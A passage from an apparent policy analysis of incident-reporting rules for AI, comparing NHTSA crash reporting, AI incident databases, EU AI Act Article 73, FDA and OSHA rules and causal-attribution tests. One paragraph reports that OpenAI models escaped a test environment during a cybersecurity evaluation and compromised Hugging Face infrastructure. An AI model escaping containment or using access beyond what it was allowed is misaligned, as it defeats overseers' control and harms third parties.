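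NHTSA's forecasts are much higher than these counts. At the pace of late 2025, a full year would bring roughly 950 crashes involving automated driving systems and 1,440 involving Level 2. NHTSA's May notice gives forecasts of 5,425 and 3,704. NHTSA says the Level 2 forecast allows for growing use, but also that it is consistent with the reports received under the revised rules. It does not reconcile the forecasts with the counts, so the forecasts don't reliably show how many crashes companies report now.

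### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Manufacturers, like the operators who file records of outages and fires, can report only the incidents they know about. What they know depends partly on the car's technology. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's web page for the crash data, explains that some vehicles transmit detailed crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others record little about whether the automation was on and transmit less. Private owners drive most Level 2 cars, so a manufacturer without good telemetry (data sent remotely from the vehicle) may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. If the owner does not mention the automation and the car kept no record that it was on, the crash may never enter the data.

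Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system show how long a manufacturer can take to learn of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed its data-collection programmes to transmit crash data.

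Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers that are technically able to receive telemetry to use it to identify and report crashes. Under the present rule, a company with better monitoring has to file more reports and has more of its crashes made public, which gives companies a reason not to improve it. NHTSA kept its definition of notice because it already covers information from any source. A company therefore can't claim that only telemetry counts as notice, but it still doesn't have to report crashes it hasn't learned about from any source. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

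The order also does not require a company to investigate after it files, only to pass on any new information it receives. In the injury case, the first report may therefore remain the only one, with the cause as uncertain as it was on the fifth day.

### Wrong labels, withheld details and a broken series

Reports can even be wrong about which system was on. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them on corrections. The error matters because the order requires companies to report different outcomes for the two kinds of system, and because a Level 2 crash always raises the question of what the driver was doing.

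Sometimes the company does not know or does not say which type was engaged. NHTSA leaves reports marked "Unknown, see Narrative" out of its charts, and it publishes incidents with no reported type in a separate file called "Other". Anyone relying on the charts will therefore miss some of the most ambiguous cases.

A company can ask NHTSA to keep all or part of a crash report's narrative confidential, along with the version of the automation software and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. These three items would be among the most useful for working out what the automation contributed. NHTSA sees the unredacted report, so the redactions mainly hinder outside researchers. Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road.

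The number of rows in the file can also exceed the number of crashes, because one crash can have an initial report, several updates, and a report from a second company with different information. NHTSA gives related reports a shared incident number, but it can fail to match them if a detail such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

The 2025 amendment also made newer crash data harder to compare with older data. NHTSA publishes older reports in a separate archive, with different data fields, and it has changed the field it uses to sort crashes by type of system. Fewer minor crashes are now reportable, which can lower the count in the same way as the FCC's higher outage threshold. NHTSA gives comparability as one reason for not changing the 30-second rule.

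### Why crash counts cannot rank manufacturers by safety

The order does not require companies to report how many of their vehicles are on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts, like outage counts, lack a measure of exposure. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular suspected defect.

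Adding mileage would not be enough, because companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| Crashes that met the reporting criteria | 100 | 60 |
| Share the manufacturer learned about | 95% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 95 | 18 |
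| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.095 | 0.09 |

Manufacturer B's cars crash three times as often per mile as Manufacturer A's. But in raw counts of reported crashes, A looks about five times worse, and B still looks slightly safer after dividing by mileage. A fair ranking would need an estimate of the crashes each company missed, perhaps from police or insurance records. It would also need to adjust for where people use the systems, because motorway and city miles carry different risks.

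The 517 automated-driving crashes and the 787 Level 2 crashes are also hard to compare because companies must report tow-aways and minor damage only for automated driving systems. In an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system had been engaged, Espeland (2026) described the results as descriptive statistics and made no safety claims.

NHTSA can still use the reports for their main purpose, since one detailed report can be enough to start an investigation, whatever the total. But a trigger designed to find cases worth investigating becomes misleading when people treat the number of reports it produces as a measure of how often such cases happen.

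### How AI incident databases collect cases

No comparable duty covers AI in general, so researchers often turn to three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each of the first two to learn how they work. Anyone can propose a case to either, and reviewers check it before publication. Submitting is voluntary and unpaid, although the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD monitor finds cases by scanning news outlets, and in 2024 it did not accept public submissions.

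A case usually enters a database after a journalist has connected some harm to AI. The injury case could easily qualify, since reporters tend to ask whether a crashed car was driving itself. The outage would also make the news, but the story would probably be about the generator, because few people outside the control room would know about the forecast. The fire might enter years later, if a lawsuit revealed the tree's low ranking.

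The AI Incident Database allows for doubt mainly through its wording. An AI system need only be "implicated", harms can be "alleged", and the data fields refer to the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the allegedly harmed parties. A disputed case can therefore be included without anyone settling the dispute. The drawback is that a well-documented failure and a bare accusation can look much the same in the data.

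Sidhu and colleagues describe one classification scheme used with the database, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. It records an AI system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it misbehave, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". These marks are close to confidence grades for the technical labels, but an editor could mark a fault as "known" and still be unsure whether it contributed to the harm. Nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to all of its incidents.

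Researchers also can't easily sort the cases by cause. A field-by-field comparison in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had a field for an incident's cause or severity. Neither recorded the AI application's version, which an investigator in the ignition case would need to find out which release of the model had ranked the tree.

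AIAAIC also has a wider scope, which includes controversies. Agarwal and Nene point to entries about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. A repository of controversies can reasonably include these harms, but no AI system's output or decision led to them, so counting AIAAIC entries as AI failures would give too high a number.

### A few submitters and a few newspapers

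Although anyone can contribute to the AI Incident Database, few people do. In May 2024 it held 657 incidents, and Agarwal and Nene found that the top seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of them. Daniel Atherton had submitted 149, or 23%. Atherton also co-wrote the paper on lessons for the database's editors, so some of this concentration comes from a small group doing most of the work of running the database.

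One of the seven "submitters" is "Anonymous", with 96 incidents, and could be any number of people. Another is AIAAIC, with 25, so the two databases overlap and a case that appears in both does not have two independent sources. Without the anonymous entries, the other six submitters account for about 56% of the incidents, so the database still relies heavily on a few contributors. If one prolific volunteer became interested in medical devices, or stopped contributing, the database could show a trend that had nothing to do with AI.

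The range of news sources is also narrow. The Guardian supplied the most reports, with 143, followed by The Verge, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Wired. All the leading sources publish in English and are based in the United States or Britain. In AIAAIC, the United States accounted for 47% of incidents, compared with 6% for China and 2% for India. A difference that large is probably due in large part to who reads and writes the news, though Americans may also use more AI.

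The same bias affects which industries appear. Media, entertainment, sports and the arts made up 21% of AIAAIC's incidents and the automotive sector nearly 10%, while energy was not among the top seven sectors. In the AI Incident Database, the most frequently named deployers were Tesla and Facebook. A forecasting tool that makes a blackout slightly larger is less newsworthy than a visible failure or one involving a famous company, so the absence of such cases from these databases is very weak evidence that they are rare.

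A legal duty to report produces far more cases, at least within its scope. The Standing General Order brought in reports of 1,304 alleged crashes in about six and a half months of 2025. That is roughly twice the number of incidents, involving all kinds of AI, that the AI Incident Database had gathered by May 2024. The comparison is rough, because a crash can qualify under the order even if the automation did nothing wrong. The databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure that no existing rule covers, but a regulator could not use them to estimate how often AI contributes to outages or fires.

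### Failures that people notice before monitors do

Companies that monitor their AI systems automatically may still need people to report many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers as well as customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, which is the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite. In other cloud services, people reported 13.7% and automated monitors caught the rest.

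The generative AI monitors also raised more false alarms. Of the incidents they reported, 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for monitors of other services and 6.6% for people reporting generative AI incidents. Removing the false alarms leaves the share of incidents reported by people almost unchanged, at about 39%, so false reports from customers do not explain the result.

This is partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from tools for other kinds of service. Some AI failures are also hard for a machine to recognise. In a closer study of high-severity incidents, Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% as "invalid inference". In these incidents, the service runs normally and returns an answer without an error message, but the answer is poor or a content filter has malfunctioned. Users often found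 these incidents. The forecast in the outage case fails in much the same way. It arrives on time and in the right format, but it is too low.

However, someone who notices a strange AI output may correctly recognize that something failed but misidentify the cause. Chen and colleagues found that faulty graphics chips could make a model produce gibberish, and that configuration mistakes, software bugs and customer misuse could also lead to unexpected output. Incidents reported by people were more likely to go to the wrong team first.

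The 38.3% figure comes from one company, and monitoring may have improved since early 2024. The records also exclude failures that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, so the figure isn't the share of all failures that monitors miss. Most of the incidents were slow services or failed deployments, which are very different from fires and injuries. Still, the finding is a good reason to start a reporting deadline when a customer complains or an engineer raises a concern, not only when an automated alarm goes off. The Standing General Order's definition of notice includes such complaints and concerns.

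## Choosing the causal link that makes an event reportable

The OECD's "leads to" wording requires a company to judge cause and effect, while NHTSA's 30-second rule only requires it to check whether its system was on. A legislator has four main attribution rules to choose from. From strictest to loosest, they make an event reportable when:

- someone has established that the AI system was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it
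- there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, though nobody has proved one
- the AI system "may have caused or contributed to" the harm
- the AI system was involved, whatever it did

### Established but-for cause

A legislature can adopt a rule close to the strictest one almost by accident, by leaving a causal verb unqualified. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". The law sets no standard of proof for "causing", so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report until it was certain that the loss of control caused the harm.

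To apply a but-for test, someone must work out what would have happened without the AI system's error. In the outage case, engineers would have to redo the day's planning with a better forecast, estimate how much spare capacity the operator would have scheduled, and simulate the generator trip with that capacity. The grid operator probably has the data for this, but the forecast's vendor does not. In the ignition case, the utility would need the old ranking and evidence that it would have sent a crew in time if the ranking had been higher.

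This rule would produce few reports, and nearly all of them would be relevant. That suits a register of confirmed failures but not an early warning system, since the cause is often still unknown when the report is due.

### Reasonable likelihood and Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act accepts a looser causal standard as well as established causation. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. High-risk systems are those the act identifies as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets different deadlines and causal wording for different harms.

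| Harm | Latest date for the report | Causal wording in Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness | A link that the provider has established, or its "reasonable likelihood" |
| Death | 10 days after awareness | A link that the provider has established or suspects |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness | None |
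| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days after awareness | None |

These are outer limits, so a provider that finds a likely link on the third day has to report immediately, though it can send an incomplete report first.

The lower standard for deaths is a useful idea for other drafters because it requires less proof when more is at stake. It can also produce odd results, since a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link, but suspicion alone does not start the duty to report immediately when the person survives with a permanent disability.

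The 15-day limit may not work as a backstop when no one has found a causal link. It runs from the day the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident", and the act's definition of that term contains the same "leads to" wording as the OECD's. A provider that sincerely believes its system had nothing to do with a fire can therefore say that it knew about the fire but was not aware of a serious incident. The two-day limit has the same problem, even though the paragraph that sets it contains no causal wording of its own.

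The provider makes this judgement about its own product, and it has financial reasons both to report and not to report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gives the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine is a reason to report doubtful cases, but a report can lead the authorities to order a recall or withdraw the product from the market, and they can act within seven days of receiving it.

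The provider may also know less about the harm than its customer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* therefore gives deployers, the organisations that use a system, 24 hours to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident they have identified. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. These rules help only if the deployer has already connected the harm to the AI system.

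### What counts as a cause under the draft guidance

In its draft guidance, the European Commission explains the link with a but-for test. The test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would still have happened if the AI system had not failed. That phrase makes the test much broader, because it includes AI systems that made harm worse. Suppose the outage case cut off 40,000 customers and a better forecast would have reduced this to 25,000. There would have been an outage either way, but the forecast was still a but-for cause of the outage in its concrete form, with 40,000 customers cut off.

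The phrase may include too much. If the better forecast would have spared only 50 of the 40,000 customers, the harm would still have taken a different concrete form. A drafter who borrows the phrase should probably require the difference to be material. The but-for test also works poorly when either of two causes alone would have produced the harm.

The draft guidance is less clear about the level of proof. It also accepts cases in which the harm would have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to occur. "More probable" suggests a likelihood above 50%, while many people would call something reasonably likely at 30%. If the vendor in the outage case put the chance that its forecast had enlarged the outage at 35%, it could defend either reporting the incident or not reporting it. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reported that industry had already broadly criticized many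 terms in the act's definition of a serious incident as undefined or vague.

The draft is clearer about human decisions. Harm counts as indirect, and so reportable, when a person acts on the AI system's output. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on that reading and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The ignition case has the same structure as the second example, with a tree in place of the patient. A manager's approval of the utility's trimming plan would not break the causal link.

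However, the link has to start from an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system, not merely from its use. The European Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. Suppose the vendor of the demand forecast documents that one day in twenty will have an error above 5%, and the outage falls on one of those days. The vendor could say the forecast performed as documented. Yet a regulator would want to know about a model whose normal errors are dangerous in a particular control room.

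### The exclusion of unexpected user error

Under the draft, a provider does not have to report an incident that is due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Harm from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse still counts. One argument for this limit is that a provider can't design for every strange use of its product and may learn little from some of them, such as using a demand forecast to bet on the weather.

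In the injury case, though, the exclusion would make the duty to report depend on the fact in dispute. The manufacturer says the driver was not watching the road. If that counts as an unexpected error, the manufacturer's own account of the crash exempts it from reporting. The better reading is that inattention is foreseeable in a driver who has handed most of the driving to a machine, but the manufacturer would be the first to decide which reading applies.

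User error is also evidence about design. If many drivers miss the same warning, the warning is probably at fault, but nobody will see the pattern if each manufacturer attributes its cases to driver error and doesn't report them. The EU's own medical-device law accounts for this by including "use-error due to ergonomic features" in its definition of an incident, which the draft guidance quotes in a footnote. A drafter could keep the exclusion for deliberate and bizarre misuse but remove it for ordinary mistakes.

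### Why most blackouts would not count

Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. Seriousness is easy to show because the draft's examples include an imminent threat to life and "disruption in social and economic activities", which would fit almost any large blackout.

Irreversibility is much harder to show because power nearly always comes back. The European Commission lists signs of an irreversible disruption:

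- physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding, or the destruction of specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore
- the permanent loss of a critical site, such as a power substation, that would take years to replace
- the loss of a satellite that would take years to replace

A blackout that burned out a large transformer could qualify as a serious incident under the act, but the 50-minute disruption in the outage case would not. Even if a bad AI forecast had caused some of the largest blackouts on record, the disruption itself would probably not have qualified, because power was restored. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because alarm software had failed in an Ohio control room and the operators did not know it. Some places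 waited four days for electricity to return. In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and the grid operators had restored the transmission network by the next morning.

The draft requires an initial report if it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, but most outages are over by then. The article's shortest deadline therefore applies to events that will hardly ever happen, while a blackout that shuts down a capital for a day triggers no report under this heading. If someone died because of the blackout, the death could itself count as a serious incident.

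But even a death might not be reportable, because the act also has an exemption for overlapping laws. If a provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent EU reporting duties, Article 73 requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. The draft applies this exemption to AI used in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because two other EU laws already require reports from those sectors. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires notice of a significant disruption to an essential service within 24 hours. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

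The draft seems to widen the exemption beyond Article 73, which limits it to providers that are subject to the other laws. In the outage case, those laws may well bind the grid operator and not the company that sold it the forecast. The draft exempts AI systems by sector, so the vendor would be excused because its customer has to report. But other paragraphs of the draft treat an irreversible disruption that someone has reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too. The final guidance would need to settle which reading is right.

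The draft's examples of what remains reportable include an AI system that cuts power to low-income areas first when supply is short, and one that ranks pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of the neighbourhood. By the same logic, the vendor of the tree-ranking model would have to report that the model neglected trees in poor districts, but not that it missed the tree that started a fire.

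The injury case is outside Article 73 for a different reason. The act leaves AI systems built into motor vehicles, aircraft and ships to the laws that govern those vehicles. Article 73 might therefore cover none of the three hypothetical cases, mainly because of its scope rather than its causal test.

### Whether the guidance is final and the duty in force

The guidance still appears to be a draft. The act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The Commission published the draft on September 26 and took comments until November 7, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins noted numerous placeholders in the text and expected a final version to apply from August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that reflects the July 2026 changes to the act, still lists the document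 as a draft. The guidance's but-for test, exclusion of user error and list of irreversible disruptions could therefore still change.

The duty's starting date is more confusing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, which is why artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a widely used unofficial copy of the act, still gives August 2, 2026, as the starting date.

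The reporting duty already exists formally, but it has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. Latvijas Banka therefore gives the two later dates for the reporting duty itself. This is the more sensible reading, although an explicit date in the article would have avoided the question.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. The European Union regulation applies the act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If a private utility bought its tree-ranking model in 2026 and the vendor never redesigned it, the duty might never apply.

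A separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. It was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI's role was clear in this case, so it is weak evidence of how companies will treat ambiguous ones.

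### Possible contribution in the medical-device rule

The United States has long used a looser link for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR Part 803, also covers AI software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of receiving information from any source that "reasonably suggests" that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. A device counts as contributing if it "was or may have been a factor", and the rule expressly includes user error, which the EU draft would partly exclude.

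Part 803 also makes reporting the default when causation is unresolved. Under the EU article, a provider that can't tell whether its system caused the harm can argue that it need not report. Under Part 803, once there is a reasonable suggestion of a link, a manufacturer must report unless it has information from which a person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. The manufacturer has to keep that information on file, where an inspector can read it.

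Two other features would suit AI incident reporting. A manufacturer can deny in the report that its device was at fault, because filing is not an admission. It also has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause a death or serious injury. In the outage case, an equivalent rule could cover a badly wrong forecast on a day when every generator kept running.

The drawback of this link is the number of reports it produces. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, many of them about malfunctions. It warns that a report does not prove that the device caused the event, and that nobody can calculate the rate of an event from the reports alone. An authority that adopted this link for AI would need staff or software to sort the reports.

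The rule also misses harms that nobody connects to an AI system. The "may have" wording lowers the level of proof, but somebody still has to suspect that the system contributed. If a diagnostic tool overlooks a tumour and the patient dies a year later, the family and the hospital may see only a cancer found too late. Similarly, after the fire in the ignition case, nothing suggests that the model contributed until someone looks up the tree's ranking.

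### Presumed connection in the workplace-injury rule

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) workplace-injury rule, 29 CFR 1904.5, an injury is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an earlier condition. That resembles the medical-device link, but the rule also presumes that an injury is work-related if it results from an event in the work environment, unless one of nine exceptions applies, so no one has to suspect a causal link first.

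If a clerk trips on a flat, dry office floor and breaks a wrist, OSHA requires the employer to record the injury, even if the employer believes the clerk was just clumsy. If the clerk chokes on a sandwich at lunch, the employer need not record it, because OSHA makes an exception for eating food for personal consumption. Other exceptions cover the common cold and car accidents in the company car park on the way to or from work. OSHA decided in advance how to treat these whole classes of event, much as NHTSA did when it dropped some minor crashes from its order.

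The presumption is close to an involvement test, with the workplace in place of the AI system, but it has a fixed list of exceptions. An AI version could presume a connection when an AI system was carrying out a safety-related task at the time of the harm, with exceptions for events such as a digger cutting a cable or a failure at a site the system does not cover. The employer's opinion about the cause would matter only when it was unclear where the harm began. Similarly, under OSHA's rule, if it is not obvious whether an injury started at work or at home, the employer must examine the employee's duties and surroundings and decide whether work contributed.

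Employers record most of these injuries only in their own logs, at least at first. OSHA requires prompt reports only for the most severe: within eight hours for a death, and within 24 hours for an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. A loose causal link is workable when most of the events it covers only have to be logged. An AI rule could copy this by having operators record every event involving an AI system but report only the severe ones. Inspectors could look up the rest in the operators' records.

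### The four rules applied to the three cases

The table assumes that each harm exceeds the severity threshold and that the law covers the system. "Reporter" means whoever has the duty to report: the grid operator, the utility or the car manufacturer.

| Attribution rule | Outage case | Ignition case | Injury case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established but-for cause | No report until engineers have reconstructed the day | No report unless the old ranking survives and a higher one would have sent a crew in time | No report while the dispute lasts |
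| Reasonable likelihood | Depends on the reporter's estimate of how much the forecast mattered | Probably no report at first; perhaps one after an investigation | Depends on whether the manufacturer believes the driver |
| May have caused or contributed | Report, once the reporter notices that the forecast was too low | Report, but only if someone checks the ranking | Report, because the driver's complaint is enough |
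| Involvement alone | Report, even if the forecast was accurate | Report only if the look-back window reaches the ranking | Report, because the system was on seconds earlier |

The two stricter rules do badly on all three cases, as expected, since the cases were chosen to be ambiguous. An involvement test is usually the loosest of the four rules, but in the ignition case it can be stricter than "may have caused or contributed". With a 30-day look-back window (the period in which the AI system's action still counts as connected), the involvement test excludes a ranking from the previous year, however strong the evidence that it contributed. The "may have" rule would require a report on the same evidence. A legislator that wants to catch both kinds of case therefore can't rely on choosing the loosest rule.

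### The argument for involvement tests

The main argument for an involvement test is that it does not rely on a party with a stake in the answer to judge causation. Under the other three rules, the first person to decide whether an AI system contributed to an incident usually works for the company that built or relied on the system. Even an honest employee may be more easily convinced that the system did not contribute.

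The bias can also favour reporting. A grid operator facing angry customers might be glad to report that a vendor's forecast "may have contributed" to a blackout, while the vendor would rather blame the generator. Under a causal rule, the number of reports would depend partly on which of them had the duty to report. An involvement test would require the same answer from both, because the forecast was in use that day.

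An involvement test is also easier to enforce. An authority can show that a manufacturer broke it by proving that the harm occurred, that the company knew of it and, from a log, that the system was switched on. Under a "reasonable likelihood" rule, the authority would have to prove that the company should have found a link likely, which could take experts on both sides. The recalls that NHTSA's crash-reporting order helped to prompt are the best evidence that an involvement test can work. But a tree ranking, unlike a driver-assistance system, has no clear on and off state, and any harm it may contribute to does not happen within seconds, as a crash does.

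Deciding whether to report an incident involving an advisory system still takes some judgement. If the grid operator's staff adjusted the AI forecast by hand before using it, they may disagree about whether the AI system was still in use. The company may also argue that its tool is not AI. The AI Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, and people could dispute whether an older statistical forecast fits. These are narrower questions than causation, and an authority can answer many of them in advance by publishing a list of tools that count.

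### The objection that AI will be involved in everything

The main objection to an involvement test is that it stops narrowing which events are reportable once AI is used everywhere. If every control room uses an AI forecast, every outage involves AI, and the test excludes none that meet the severity threshold.

A numerical example helps separate two versions of this worry. Suppose a country has 1,000 outages a year that are large enough to report, and AI forecasts contribute to 4% of the outages at operators that use them.

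| Situation | Reports under the involvement test | Reports in which the forecast contributed | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of outages are at operators with AI forecasts | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 95% of outages are at operators with AI forecasts | 950 | 38 | 4% |
| 10% are at operators with AI forecasts, but any AI use in the company counts, and every company has some | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |

As AI forecasts spread from the first situation to the second, the share of outages that the test removes falls from 90% to 5%. Each report is still as likely to be relevant if the forecasts stay equally reliable. The authority has more to read because there are more AI-related outages to find. In the third situation, the reports are mostly waste, because the outages involve AI only in that somebody at the company used a chatbot to draft an email.

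Tying the test to tasks would address the third situation. A rule could list demand forecasting, switching and the ranking of maintenance work, and ignore AI used for anything else. A list of tasks gives vendors less to dispute than a description of purposes. Under the AI Act, for example, whether an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The Digital Omnibus narrowed that term to exclude systems used solely for things like "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency", unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The classification also depends on the purpose the provider has given the system, so a vendor could market its demand forecast as a way to save money on spare capacity and then dispute whether its failure endangers anyone.

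The second situation is a smaller problem where operators already report by severity. The grid operator has to report a large outage anyway, so AI involvement only adds a question to the form. That question should change as AI spreads. When 95% of control rooms use an AI forecast, the authority learns little from knowing that one was in use, but it still benefits from knowing the product and version. If one release was in use during far more outages than its market share would suggest, the authority has a lead that no single operator could have provided.

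Where no such form exists, the extra reports are a real burden, and a legislator may reasonably prefer the OSHA approach of a broad log and a short list of events to report. Either way, an involvement test needs a second way to trigger a report in cases like the fire. A rule could require a report if an AI system was performing a listed task within the look-back window, or if the reporter has information that reasonably suggests an AI system may have contributed, however long ago. The first condition would cover the outage and the crash without requiring anyone to judge what caused them. The second would cover the fire once somebody had found the ranking.

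## Attributing an event when AI is one cause among several

A rule covering AI systems that "may have contributed" to a harm must define contribution. In the outage case, a bad forecast and a generator trip both preceded the blackout, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the forecast contributed. Lawyers and computer scientists have developed several exact definitions, which give the same result in easy cases but different results in harder ones, where a grid operator would most need guidance.

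### Three versions of the outage

Suppose the grid operator schedules enough generation to meet the forecast and keeps another 500 megawatts in reserve. Demand then exceeds the forecast by 300 megawatts, and a generator supplying 400 megawatts trips. The reserves cover 500 megawatts of the 700-megawatt shortfall, and customers go without the other 200. The table shows this scenario and two worse ones. The figures are illustrative and larger than those in the earlier outage case.

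| Megawatts | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Generation lost in the trip | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Unserved demand | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Unserved demand if the forecast had been accurate | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Unserved demand if the generator had kept running | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In version A, the forecast error and the trip are both but-for causes, because the reserves could have covered either alone. In version B, an outage would have happened even with a perfect forecast, so only the trip is a but-for cause of an outage occurring. The forecast error still made the outage four times as large.

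In version C, neither factor is a but-for cause of an outage, because either alone would have exhausted the reserves. A company that applied the but-for test to each factor in turn would find that nothing caused the blackout. The forecast in version C is also twice as bad as in version A, yet a strict but-for rule would require a report only in version A.

### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

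Courts have faced the same problem in fire cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, two fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property, though either fire alone would have destroyed it. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. According to Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), most scholars consider Wright's test an improvement on Hart and Honoré's version.

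Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", a condition contributed to a result if and only if it was a necessary part of a set of existing conditions that together were sufficient for the result (Wright 2001, *Once More into the Bramble Bush*). To apply the test, an investigator picks some of the conditions that existed, checks that together they were enough to produce the harm, and then takes away the condition in question. If the rest are no longer enough, that condition contributed.

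In version C, one such set contains the 600-megawatt forecast error and the 500-megawatt reserves, but not the trip. This set is enough for an outage, but not without the error, so the error contributed. A matching set with the trip in place of the error shows that the trip contributed too. Version A has only one sufficient set, and both causes are necessary in it, so the NESS test gives the same answer as the but-for test.

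Version B is harder because the trip was enough to cause the outage without the error, while the error was not enough without the trip. The error still contributed under Wright's account, which allows an investigator to count only part of a cause. The 300-megawatt error plus 250 of the 600 megawatts lost in the trip comes to 550, which exceeds the reserves, and the error is necessary for that set to be sufficient.

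Wright defends this step with a variation on a 1904 New York case in which 26 mill owners had each let a little sewage into a creek. Suppose 15 discharges were enough to ruin the land downstream, and one owner made 15 while another made 11. The second owner's 11 plus any four of the first owner's would have been enough, so both owners contributed. Some legal theorists accept the NESS test but reject this step, because the first owner actually made all 15 discharges, not just four. The step seems right for pollution and for megawatts, because the units are interchangeable and nobody can say which ones did the damage.

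The test also excludes causes that arrived too late. If one fire burns a house down before a second reaches it, the second did not contribute, however large it was. Similarly, suppose a trip blacks out a town from noon to midnight, and a badly wrong AI forecast of that evening's peak would have caused an outage at six o'clock. The forecast did not contribute to the blackout, because the power was already off. A regulator may well want to hear about the forecast, but as a near miss, under a rule written for near misses.

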